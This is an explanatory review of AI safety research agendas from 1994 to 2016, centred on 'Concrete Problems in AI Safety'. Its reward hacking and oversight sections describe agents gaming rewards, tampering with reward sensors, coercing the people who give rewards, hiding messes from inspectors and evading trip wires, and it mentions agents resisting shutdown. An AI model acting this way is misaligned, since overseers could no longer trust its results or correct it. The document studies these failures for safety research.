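# Research problem lists and framings in near-term AI safety, from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" to 2026

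## Problem lists in AI safety before 2016

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, especially harm that their builders did not intend. Much of the field's argument about what to work on has taken the form of problem lists, which are published sets of specific open questions for other researchers to take up. The best-known is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Every list depends on a framing, a way of dividing up and naming a problem that determines what counts as its cause and what counts as progress on it. A research agenda adds priorities, methods and measures of success to a list and its framing.

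Several calls for safety research came before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), the earliest by more than twenty years. Most gave researchers in machine learning (the branch of AI in which software learns rules from data or from trial and error) very little they could test in experiments.

### How a system learns from a score

A programmer could write a robot vacuum cleaner's rules by hand. In machine learning, the programmer instead writes a formula, called the objective function, that scores the robot's behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the robot's software to raise the score. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and observing the results, researchers call this function the reward. The robot's policy is the rule that picks its next action, given what its sensors detect. Early in training, the policy is close to random. The algorithm tries actions,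 records which ones led to more reward, and shifts the policy towards them. If the robot collects rewards $r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_T$ over a session, training searches for the policy with the highest expected total $r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T$. Anything the programmer cares about but left out of the formula has no direct influence on which policy training selects.

A designer who wants a robot to keep a floor clean may find cleanliness hard to measure, and so reward the robot for the amount of dirt that enters its container. This amount is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) repeats a textbook example in which a robot that can also empty its container dumps the dirt and cleans it up again, over and over. A training algorithm that works correctly can produce this behavior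 because the reward formula is wrong. If the room holds ten grams of dirt and each gram earns one point, a robot that cleans once and stops scores 10. A robot that then dumps and re-collects the dirt nine times scores 100, but the floor is no cleaner at the end.

A system with a good formula can still fail if conditions differ between training, when the algorithm changes the policy, and deployment, when people use the result. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that learns its habits in an office and then works on a factory floor, where some of those habits are dangerous. The same problem occurs in ordinary software. Steinhardt (2015), in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, cites a program for identifying names in text that was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% on another that looked very similar.

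### What a problem list does for a young field

Five years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) still reported that researchers recognised the importance of safety but often could not tell which problems to prioritise or how to make progress. A problem list names questions, so that people in different places can tell they are working on the same one, and it gives newcomers somewhere to start. It also determines what counts as a result, often without explicit argument. For example, a list of questions that call for proofs will mostly attract mathematicians and produce mathematical results.

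In *The steering problem*, Christiano (2015) observed that most safety work began with a vague question, such as how to make an AI do good things, and moved quickly to a narrow, precise one. Precision helps people make progress, but most of the work is in narrowing the question, and so are most of the opportunities for error. Early choices probably mattered more because so few people were making them. According to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), two of the main organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, each ran on about $1 million a year.

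### Harm as a rule for planners, 1994

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, the first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to write that law down for a real machine. They subtitled the paper "a call to arms" and addressed it to AI researchers, in practice those who built planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole as ordered but leaves the steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files.

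They posed four questions: how to formalise harm, how to avoid it without impossible amounts of computation, how to settle conflicts between avoiding harm and reaching a goal, and when to stop people from harming themselves. Their partial answer was a pair of constraints. The stronger is called dont-disturb. Let $C$ be a condition in formal logic, $W_0$ a description of the world before the agent acts, and $W_j$ a description after its $j$-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every step $j$ and every way $\theta$ of filling in the condition's variables,

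$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta.$$

Under dont-disturb, wherever the condition held at the start, it must still hold after every action, but the agent need not repair existing violations. The weaker constraint, restore, applies only when the plan is finished and covers tidying up, such as re-compressing files that the agent had to open. Weld and Etzioni gave dont-disturb priority over human orders, and human orders priority over restore.

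The planner enforces dont-disturb while building a plan by comparing each of an action's effects with each constraint before adding the action. For example, a constraint might require that every file either still exist or have a copy on tape. If the planner is considering deleting a paper with no copy, it can first write the paper to tape, or it can reject the deletion and look for another way to free up space. Two further options cover effects that change nothing and effects that occur only under certain conditions. Each check takes little computation, but the constraints can still make the overall search for a plan longer.

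Planning researchers could build on Weld and Etzioni's method, and the two reported that tidying worked without trouble in the cases they had tried. The method was of little use to machine-learning researchers because it assumes that the agent starts with complete and correct information, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action's effects are certain and listed in advance. A policy learned by trial and error comes with no such list, so the planner's test cannot be applied to it. Weld and Etzioni named relaxing the assumptions of a static world and complete information as the most important open question. Seven years later, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) presented their work in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* as a response to the call to arms.

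### Theory before systems, 2014

MIRI's researchers worried about a problem on a different scale, superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. They expected such a system to resist correction by default, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. MIRI announced its technical research agenda on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview*. In the agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure that the agent cooperates while its programmers fix their mistakes. A forum post, *MIRI posts its technical research agenda*, described the intended readers as mainly technical, including AI scientists.

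The agenda covers six topics and states many of its questions as named technical problems. One concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When an agent plays against a perfect copy of itself, standard causal reasoning holds the copy's choice fixed and recommends betrayal, even though the copy must make the same choice as the agent. The problem is to find a theory of "what would happen if" that gives the right answer in such cases. Another problem is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

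Most of these questions were deliberately posed so that an answer would be a definition or a theorem. Soares and Fallenstein defended this approach with an example from chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible moves. No computer could carry out that search, but programmers learned from the description what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein argued that without an equivalent description of general intelligence, anyone testing a practical system would be relying on intuition, and that theory has to come first where mistakes can put lives at risk. They also held that it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin work on aligning real smarter-than-human systems without working designs for them.

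One reader objected to that argument straight away in a comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The reader doubted that a useful theory of safety could arrive before advanced capability, and thought the two would have to develop together. The reader also said that even a primitive prototype had proved immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The crux is whether today's systems resemble future ones closely enough for researchers to learn anything about the future ones by studying them. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that their work might turn out to be irrelevant, but answered that any attempt to prepare in advance carries this risk.

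Amodei and colleagues later described MIRI's research as more philosophical than their own and noted that it had not focused much on modern machine learning. That is mostly fair to the 2014 agenda, though one of its problems is close to an experiment. The task is to identify what a set of training examples leaves unspecified, so that the system can ask its operators about it. Soares and Fallenstein remarked that this problem is not unique to value learning (getting a system to learn what people want), but they proposed no dataset or test for it. MIRI researchers addressed machine learning more directly in a second agenda (Taylor et al., 2016).

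### The open letter and the essays of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico. The institute's open letter that followed, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, urged AI researchers to work on making systems beneficial as well as capable. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter, including many Fellows of the AAAI, a leading society of AI researchers, and the total eventually passed 8,000. The signatories included Weld, Etzioni, Soares, Fallenstein, Steinhardt and Christiano, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, pioneers of the neural-network methods behind modern AI. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, reported that on 15 January Elon Musk announced $10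 million for research grants.

The letter itself is short. The substance is in the document by Russell and colleagues that accompanied it, which runs from forecasting job losses and assigning liability for self-driving cars to computer science proper. There they distinguish four kinds of work:

- **Verification:** proving that a system has the formal properties its designers asked for.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system with those properties does not behave badly anyway.
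- **Security:** preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- **Control:** keeping meaningful human control once the system is running.

Their account of validity is the most exact part. A proof about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". The agent can still be harmful when the proof is correct, either because $\phi$ is false in the real world or because $\psi$ is the wrong requirement. The vacuum cleaner that recycles its dirt is an example of a bad $\psi$. No proof can rule out a bad $\psi$, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

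The document maps areas of research but seldom says which system to train, on what task, or what to measure, so a machine-learning researcher who agreed with all of it would still have had to design the experiments. There are exceptions, such as a suggestion, made in part of a sentence, to study simple systems that acquire resources as a step towards other goals. The document notes that the existing mathematics of guarantees for learning systems mostly covers unrealistically simple settings and needs prohibitively large amounts of data even there. Its breadth probably helped the letter collect signatures, since people who disagreed about priorities could all sign, but it also left readers to choose what to work on. The institute's grants had a bearing on what came next, because they supported Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 paper.

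Two informal pieces from 2015 came closer to what an experimenter needed. Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, wrote his essay for other researchers and began with familiar complaints that learned models are opaque, hard to split into parts, fragile when the data change, and unpredictable in new situations. He thought these were failures of ordinary engineering and that highly capable AI would need extra precautions. One reason was that a system with false beliefs can detect its wrong predictions, whereas a system with the wrong values may never get evidence of its error. He proposed five research directions: learning values, learning from indirect or unreliable evidence, formal specification, transparency, and strategic assessment of risks. He attached no tasks or measures to these directions. On formal specification, he could not say what formal language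 would express even the requirement that a speech system transcribe correctly.

Christiano also tried to engage other researchers, by stating the large problem precisely instead of replacing it with a small one. He asked whether a programmer given human-level cognitive abilities as a black box, which could be used but not inspected, could write a program as useful as a well-motivated human with the same abilities. The question is clear enough to argue about, but nobody could test an answer in 2015 because no such black box existed.

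### What "near-term" means

Steinhardt headed his list of directions "Long-term Goals, Near-term Research". In the sense that matters for the problem lists, a problem is near-term if researchers can study it on existing systems, whatever their motive. For example, a researcher who wants better vacuum cleaners and one who fears superintelligence can run the same experiment on a robot that gets reward without doing its task as intended.

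Other writers use "near-term" to describe the harm instead of the research. Baum (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, listed the automation of race and gender bias, excessive violence by military robots, and injuries from self-driving cars as near-term problems, and reported that many AI researchers saw the attention to superintelligence as irrelevant or worse. Bias in a system already in use is near-term in both senses. The senses differ on a question like the shutdown button, which people can pose at any time but can test only on a system able to resist being switched off. A problem that could not be tested in 2015 therefore becomes near-term once systems acquire the abilities it assumes.

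Researchers who take distant risks seriously also have reason to work this way. According to a blogger's notes, *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, Amodei, a co-author of the 2016 paper, argued that safety research should be worth doing as ordinary machine learning even for people who ignore the long term, because experiments then keep correcting it and it is more likely to be useful later. Olah, in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, introduced the 2016 paper by calling most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". That description is too harsh for the work of Weld and Etzioni, who had specified an algorithm in detail, including its running time, but a researcher training neural networks in 2015 could not have run it on them.

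## The five problems of the 2016 paper

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016. Its six authors worked at Google Brain (then one of Google's AI research groups), OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wrote for people who train neural networks. In an interview by the risk researcher Seth Baum for the Future of Life Institute (Conn, *Transcript*, 2016), Amodei explained that earlier work on how machine learning goes wrong was spread across literatures with little connection to each other, and often concerned a single application. He wanted one document that reviewed this work and set an agenda for more. As a result, the paper is uneven. It largely reviews existing work on exploration and changed conditions, which researchers had studied for years, while for badly chosen objectives it offers ideas that Amodei and colleagues described as preliminary.

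### What counts as an accident

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real-world AI system. The results are unexpected, and the designer may have defined the intended task only informally. A program that a criminal trains to break into websites is not an accident under this definition, because it does what its designer intended. Critics later disputed using the designer's intent as the standard, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) re-examined three of the five problems against real cases.

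The paper sorts accidents by where in the design process something went wrong. If a system that had learned perfectly from unlimited data would still do harm, its objective function is wrong, and the accident is either a side effect or reward hacking. Scalable oversight covers cases where the designer knows the right objective, or could evaluate it by asking a person, but frequent evaluation is impractical and the system extrapolates badly from the few evaluations it gets. Safe exploration and distributional shift concern the remaining cases, in which the objective is right and a system with perfect beliefs would behave well, but the real system decides badly because it has too little data, unrepresentative data, or a model too simple to capture the facts.

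In a talk soon after publication, Amodei called this scheme one framework among many. He also mentioned a fourth kind of failure he had left aside, covering ordinary software faults and security holes in the larger system around the learned part. He later told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had tried to think about what can go wrong conceptually rather than how powerful the system is. A wrong objective can spoil the behaviour of a video-game player, a cleaning robot or a machine with human-level intelligence.

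Olah described the five problems as "minor issues today", but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" names three trends that would make them worse: wider use of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and more autonomy. A speech recogniser that only shows text to a user can do limited damage, whereas a program that controls an industrial process can do harm before anyone can step in.

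### Side effects

Amodei and colleagues illustrate side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot scores the same whether or not the vase breaks, so breaking it to save even a little time is worthwhile.

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for every step. The direct path takes 5 steps and goes through the vase, while a detour takes 7 steps and avoids it.

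| Path | Steps | Vase | Score | Score if breaking the vase costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5 | Broken | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Detour | 7 | Intact | 10 − 7 = 3 | 10 − 7 = 3 |

Training favours the direct path, which breaks the vase, unless the designer adds a penalty of more than 2 points for breaking it. But the designer has to think of the vase beforehand, and the penalty does not protect the walls or the electrical sockets.

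A general solution seemed possible to Amodei and colleagues because side effects resemble each other more than tasks do. A painting robot and a cleaning robot have different goals, but neither should knock over the furniture. They also expected unplanned changes to be bad on average, since the way things stand may already reflect what people prefer. Both points favour a penalty on change itself. Let $s_0$ be the state of the world at the start, $s_i$ the state at step $i$, and $d(s_i, s_0)$ a measure of how far apart the two are. The agent's score at step $i$ could then be

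$$r_i - \lambda\, d(s_i, s_0),$$

where $r_i$ is the ordinary reward and $\lambda$ sets how heavily change counts.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls it very naive to penalize the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state and the starting state. An agent with this penalty resists all change, including natural changes. If a person walks in and moves a chair, the distance goes up although the robot did nothing, and the robot can raise its score by putting the chair back or by getting in the person's way. Weld and Etzioni's "dont-disturb" rule from 1994 also compares the present with the starting state, but they assumed that only the agent changes the world.

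A better version compares two predicted futures, one in which the agent follows its current policy and one in which it follows a passive policy, $\pi_{\text{null}}$, such as standing still. The chair doesn't count, because the person moves it in both futures, but the vase does, because it breaks in only one. However, "passive" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops its motors while carrying a heavy box will drop the box. The paper therefore suggests replacing $\pi_{\text{null}}$ with a policy already known to be safe, even if inefficient, and looking for improvements from there. The result still depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan is constant if the description records only that it is on, but changes all the time if the description includes the position of the blades.

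An agent could also learn the penalty. A designer would train it on many tasks, keep the parameters for doing the task separate from those for avoiding damage, and transfer only the latter to new tasks.

Another idea was to penalise an agent's ability to affect things, whether or not it uses that ability. It would be better, for instance, if a cleaning robot never took a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even with no plan to use the water there. Researchers already had a related measure called empowerment, which is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's future actions $A$ and the future state $S$:

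$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S).$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much an observer could learn about the actions from the state that follows. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, and an agent with the key has more, because it can reach and change more of the world.

Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world rather than how much the agent changes it. If an agent can only press a button or leave it alone, the resulting state contains at most $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of information about its choice, even if the button cuts off power to a million homes. If a bystander writes down 20 such choices about a button connected to nothing, the notebook holds 20 bits, and the agent counts as far more empowered although it has had almost no effect. Penalizing empowerment could even give an agent a reason to smash a vase now, because that removes the option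 of smashing it later. Amodei and colleagues described these flaws themselves and kept the idea only as evidence that a simple formula can capture something as general as influence.

The paper's remaining proposals on side effects start from the fact that some are welcome. An agent doesn't need to prevent a change that everyone likes, so ideally it should model what other people want and avoid harming their interests. One approach is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent and a person work together towards the person's goals, but the paper describes practical systems of this kind as a long way off. An agent could also start out uncertain about its reward function, with a built-in expectation that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. This would make the agent cautious, but again requires a baseline for measuring change.

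### Reward hacking

Side effects are changes to things the reward formula leaves out. In reward hacking, the agent scores well on the formula in a way that defeats its purpose, like a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt to collect it again. In another of the paper's examples, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit that keeps time, but the algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer.

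Amodei and colleagues argued that such cases have general causes that researchers can study, and are not just unrelated mistakes by individual designers. They named six of these causes.

| Source | How the score and the purpose come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observed goals | The reward depends on what the agent's sensors detect and not on the state of the world | A robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes |
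| Complicated systems | More code and more available strategies mean more bugs to exploit | Skilled button-pressing can make *Super Mario World* run arbitrary code |
| Abstract rewards | A neural network that judges an abstract concept gives very high scores to some odd inputs | Inputs that someone has crafted to fool a network |
| Goodhart's law | A measure tracks success only until a system optimises it hard | A robot that earns reward for using bleach pours it down the drain |
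| Feedback loops | One part of the objective amplifies itself | Popular advertisements get larger type, so they draw more clicks and then even larger type |
| Environmental embedding | Some physical device computes the reward, and the agent can reach it | A game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts its score |

Even when an agent can observe only part of its environment, any true objective has, in principle, an equivalent reward function that uses only the agent's actions and observations. That function often involves long-term dependencies too complicated for anyone to use it. The paper treats environmental embedding, which lets an agent tamper with the mechanism that produces its reward, as especially hard to avoid. Such tampering is usually called wireheading, and it is most worrying when a person supplies the reward, since the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm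 that person. An agent that has found an easy source of reward also has no reason to give it up.

The paper lists ten possible defences, most of which address only some of these causes. Capping the reward is the easiest to check. If the designer caps the vacuum cleaner's total reward at 10, the score for cleaning once, the robot gains nothing by recycling the dirt. A cap on each step would fail because the robot could keep collecting for longer. No cap helps with the robot that closes its eyes, because it gets the full reward without an unusually high score.

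Several defences are meant to stop the agent from tampering with its own reward. A designer can fix the reward function before the agent starts acting, so that the agent cannot influence it, but then the designer cannot correct it later. A designer can also train the agent so that it never learns how its reward is produced. If the agent plans ahead, the designer can base its reward on the future states it anticipates instead of the present one, so that a plan to overwrite the reward function is penalised before the agent carries it out. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a person who would enjoy an addictive drug once hooked but does not want to become an addict.

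The paper also suggests making the reward function an agent, because a fixed reward function cannot respond to an agent that searches it for weaknesses. This second agent would look for situations that the first agent rates highly but a person would rate poorly. It would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that the paper does not explain.

Other suggestions are closer to ordinary engineering. Designers can verify the critical parts of the code, isolate the agent from the reward signal, or harden a learned reward against inputs that fool neural networks. They can also combine several rewards, which works unless the agent finds one exploit that raises them all. Finally, they can plant a weakness as a trip wire and stop the agent if it exploits it, although a capable enough agent might recognise the trip wire and misbehave somewhere less obvious.

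### Scalable oversight

A user could judge a cleaning robot properly by spending a few hours inspecting the office, but nobody can do this for every attempt the robot makes in training. Designers instead rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user looks happy or whether any dirt is visible. Amodei and colleagues point out that these signals bring back both earlier problems. A score for visible dirt leaves out the vase and rewards the robot for hiding a mess. The sorting rule therefore doesn't separate the problems as cleanly as it seems to. A designer who cannot evaluate the right objective often enough trains the robot on a wrong one, so the same hidden mess could count as reward hacking or as a failure of oversight.

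In Conn's transcript, Baum suggested that a robot could learn what to throw away without much difficulty. Amodei answered with the example of a concert ticket, which is valuable before the concert and rubbish afterwards. A robot could get every such object right by asking its owner, but few people would buy a robot that asked so often.

The paper's main framework for the problem is semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of its steps or episodes (complete attempts at the task), rather than throughout training as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Researchers still evaluate the agent on the reward from every episode, whether or not it saw that reward. The rewards it sees can be selected at random, or, in the active version, the agent chooses when to ask for them and tries to learn as much as possible from few requests.

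The proposed test gives an agent a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and shows it the reward on a random 10% of episodes. With 1,000 episodes, the crudest method discards the 900 without a visible reward and learns slowly from the other 100. The test measures whether a better method can learn nearly as fast as an agent that sees all 1,000 rewards.

The 900 unrewarded episodes still show which actions lead to which states, so the agent can use them to improve its model of the environment, or its estimates of how promising each state is compared with the states that tend to follow it. It can also train a second model on the 100 visible rewards to predict the missing ones, and give uncertain predictions less weight. Amodei and colleagues expected agents to succeed at the pole task, where the reward is simple, and proposed Atari games as the next step. An agent there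 could ask how many points it got when an enemy ship blew up, then rely on the on-screen score. In harder variants, the agent could alter the displayed score without changing the real one. A year later, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions.

The hope is that the office robot can learn a chain of approximations to its real reward. From a few detailed inspections, it learns that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the inspector's verdict, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. The paper adds that this might reward openness, because a robot that hides a mess under the rug makes the user's reaction a less reliable guide to the real reward, and so loses useful information. The argument requires the occasional inspection to be reliable, though.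 If the inspector never lifts the rug either, the robot loses nothing by hiding the mess.

Amodei and colleagues also suggest giving the system rough rules or overall statistics instead of verdicts on single decisions, and arranging agents in a hierarchy. The top agent sets subtasks for the lower agents and rewards them frequently, so only the top agent has to learn from the rare true reward. In a footnote, they admit that the lower agents may fail to serve the top agent's goals, much as the top agent may fail to serve people.

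### Safe exploration

An agent that learns by trial and error must sometimes try actions that look worse than the best one it knows, to find out whether they are better. Common methods for doing this take no account of danger. Epsilon-greedy occasionally chooses an action at random, and R-max treats untried actions as promising. In an Atari game the worst result is a lost game, but a robot helicopter that explores this way can fly into the ground. Amodei and colleagues warn that more sophisticated exploration might be even worse, because an agent that follows one bad plan for many steps can do more damage than one that makes scattered random errors.

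Engineers usually prevent dangerous exploration with hand-written rules. For example, a helicopter's software can override the learned policy and gain height whenever the ground is too close. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid. Even so, a little prior knowledge is often enough to help an agent choose a safer way to explore. The paper gives the example of a person who wants to learn about tigers, and who needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

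Researchers had studied this problem more than any of the others, and the paper groups their methods into six families. One family changes what the agent maximises. Suppose a manoeuvre earns 10 points 99% of the time and loses 500 points the other 1%, while a safe alternative always earns 4. The manoeuvre's expected reward is $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 500 = 4.9$, so an agent that maximises expected reward will choose it. The agent will choose the safe alternative if it instead maximises its worst-case reward, or if it must keep the chance of a large loss below, say, 0.1%. In 2016 nobody had tested these criteria with deep neural networks.

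Expert demonstrations reduce the need to explore, and the agent can then stay close to what the expert did. Simulators let the agent make mistakes where they do no harm. But no simulator captures every complex situation, so some real-world exploration will probably still be needed.

Two further families of methods rely on the agent being able to recover from a bad action. In bounded exploration, the agent may act freely inside a region where even the worst action is reversible, as a small drone can when it is high above the ground. If designers have a policy they trust and a model of the environment, they can instead allow any action from which the trusted policy could still recover, such as a dive that leaves time to pull up. In the last family, a person approves risky actions. This runs into the problem of scalable oversight, because the agent may take too many actions, or take them too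 quickly, for anyone to judge. The agent would have to recognise which actions are risky and find something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

### Distributional shift

A cleaning robot trained in a factory may try to wash an office pet with soap, because it has never seen an animal. A system in new conditions can perform badly and still be highly confident in its output. Several of the paper's authors had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and found that they transcribed noisy speech badly but with high confidence. A safety check that depends on a learned model, such as a camera system that judges whether the route ahead is clear, can also fail without any sign that something is wrong.

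In the paper's notation, training data come from a distribution $p_0$, and the data the model receives in use come from $p^*$. Amodei and colleagues want a model that often performs well on $p^*$ and can detect when it is performing badly. The designer has many labelled examples from $p_0$, each an input $x$ with its correct answer $y$, but few or no labels for data from $p^*$.

One way forward is to assume covariate shift, an idea that *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits to Shimodaira's work in 2000. The assumption is that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and answers does not:

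$$p_0(x) \neq p^*(x), \qquad p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x).$$

If this assumption holds, the designer can estimate performance in the new conditions from old data alone by weighting each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$. This gives more weight to inputs that are more common in the new conditions.

Take a robot that looks at a patch of floor and decides whether it needs cleaning. Say it is wrong on 2% of carpet and 30% of tile, and the building where it trained was 90% carpet. Its overall error there is

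$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 30\% = 4.8\%.$$

In a building with equal amounts of carpet and tile, the same robot, making the same judgements, has an error of

$$0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 16\%.$$

The designer can predict this without any labels from the new building by weighting each carpet example by $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each tile example by $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The weighted error on the old data is then $0.9 \times 0.56 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 5 \times 30\%$, which again comes to 16%. The designer can also retrain the robot with these weights, so that it learns more from the tile it has seen.

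The estimate becomes unstable when the two settings differ greatly. If only one of 1,000 training examples showed tile, its weight would be $0.5/0.001 = 500$, and that example would supply half of the estimate. If the robot had never seen tile, the weight would be infinite.

Worse, the designer cannot check the assumption with the data at hand. Suppose the dark marks on the old tile were dirt, but identical marks in the new building are permanent stains. The robot's photographs look just as they would if covariate shift held, but the correct answers have changed. The error on tile might now be 60%, which makes the overall error 31%. The weighted estimate is still 16%, and nothing in the old labels or the new photographs reveals the mistake. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) explains that comparing the full relation between inputs and answers takes labelled data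 from both settings. The designer made the assumption because new labels were scarce, but labelling a sample of floor in the new building could expose the mistake.

Amodei and colleagues considered this particularly bad for safety because it permits silent failures, and they discussed ways to assume less. A designer might assume, for example, that the proportion of dirty patches changes but their appearance does not. They thought such assumptions were easier to test, but models that use them fail more badly when another part of the model is wrong. A designer can also model only the system's errors and use unlabelled data to estimate how often the system fails, even where it cannot give good answers. This also requires an assumption, for instance about how the errors depend on each other.

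*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* expresses the hope that a single method might one day estimate performance reliably across many kinds of task. However, *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that the same labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs can be consistent with one error rate under covariate shift and another if the proportions of the answers have changed. Any method that estimates the error rate correctly in one case will be wrong in the other. A method could still work well on the shifts that occur in practice, but only if those shifts fit its assumptions.

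A more practical suggestion was to train on many different distributions, which one of the paper's authors had found worked for speech. As far as the authors knew, researchers had left mostly unexplored the question of what a system should do after it notices unfamiliar conditions. It could ask a person or fall back on a cautious policy. An agent that can act could also, for example, move closer to a speaker it cannot hear, or test an unfamiliar chemical in a controlled setting first.

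### The proposed experiments and the topics left out

Each problem comes with at least one suggested experiment.

| Problem | Experiment | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An agent moves a block through a new random layout of vases in every episode | It avoids the vases although nobody has told it to |
| Reward hacking | A simulated world contains natural ways for an agent to distort its own perception, known as delusion boxes | It achieves the real goal and is not fooled by the distortions |
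| Scalable oversight | An agent sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes, first in control tasks and then in Atari games | It learns nearly as fast as with every reward visible |
| Safe exploration | An agent learns in a broad set of toy environments with different kinds of catastrophe | One design learns to avoid the catastrophes in all of them |
| Distributional shift | A speech recogniser trains on a standard dataset and then faces noisy and accented speech | Its confidence matches its accuracy, with no loss on the original data |

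A graduate student could have started on most of these experiments in 2016, which is the main difference from the agendas of the two years before. The oversight test is the most exact, because it specifies the fraction of rewards to provide and the result to compare against. The vase experiment is easy to build but harder to interpret. A researcher has to know which objects are the vases to grade the agent, but the worry about real environments is that nobody can list everything worth protecting. Amodei and colleagues tried to limit this problem with random layouts, and wanted any successful method to be tried next in real environments and entirely new applications.

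OpenAI, one of the groups involved in the paper, reported in its announcement, *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), that some of the problems were already part of OpenAI Gym, its toolkit for testing reinforcement learning. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) presented a broader set of toy environments in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*.

Near the end, the paper names six related topics and sets them aside, while expressing strong support for work on them:

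- privacy, when systems learn from sensitive data such as medical records
- fairness, or how to make sure that systems do not discriminate
- security, meaning what an attacker can do to a legitimate system
- abuse, in which the attacker uses a system against other people
- transparency, or how to understand what a complicated system is doing
- policy, meaning how to predict and respond to the economic and social consequences

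Security and abuse involve intent to harm, so they fall outside the definition of an accident. Fairness is harder to exclude, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledged that many of these topics overlap with their own. A Google photo service that labelled people of colour as gorillas was clearly discriminatory, and it was also one of the failures that had drawn Amodei to safety. In Conn's transcript, he explained the error to Baum as distributional shift, since much of the training data showed white people and the system did not detect that its input was new.

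## How the 2016 list was received and what became of its problems

### Why Amodei and Olah wrote the paper

In the summer of 2016, Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four White House symposia on AI research. She noticed that speakers kept insisting on discussing only short-term issues, then described work on control and transparency that would matter just as much for more advanced systems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out during this dispute over short-term and long-term issues. When Amodei and Seth Baum were Conn's guests, Amodei told Baum that he had aimed for the space between scattered technical papers and visionary writing about the far future.

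Amodei gives a more casual account in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the company's founders. He and Olah worked side by side at Google Brain, and he was putting off another project. People usually talked about safety in abstract terms, so the two decided to write down open problems and connect them to the machine learning of the day, a connection that was then almost a strange idea.

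Another founder, almost certainly Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously, so the plan was to collect problems that people already found reasonable, often from existing literature, and to recruit credible authors at several institutions. The founder also talked to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper. Looking back, the founder doubts that it picked the right problems but thinks it was important as a "consensus-building exercise".

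If that account is right, agreement was one criterion for inclusion, and it probably favoured topics, such as safe exploration, that already had a research literature. The account also fits the tone of the 2016 announcement, in which Olah called the five problems long-term research questions and "minor issues today" in the same sentence. A reader could accept both descriptions without believing any forecast about superintelligence.

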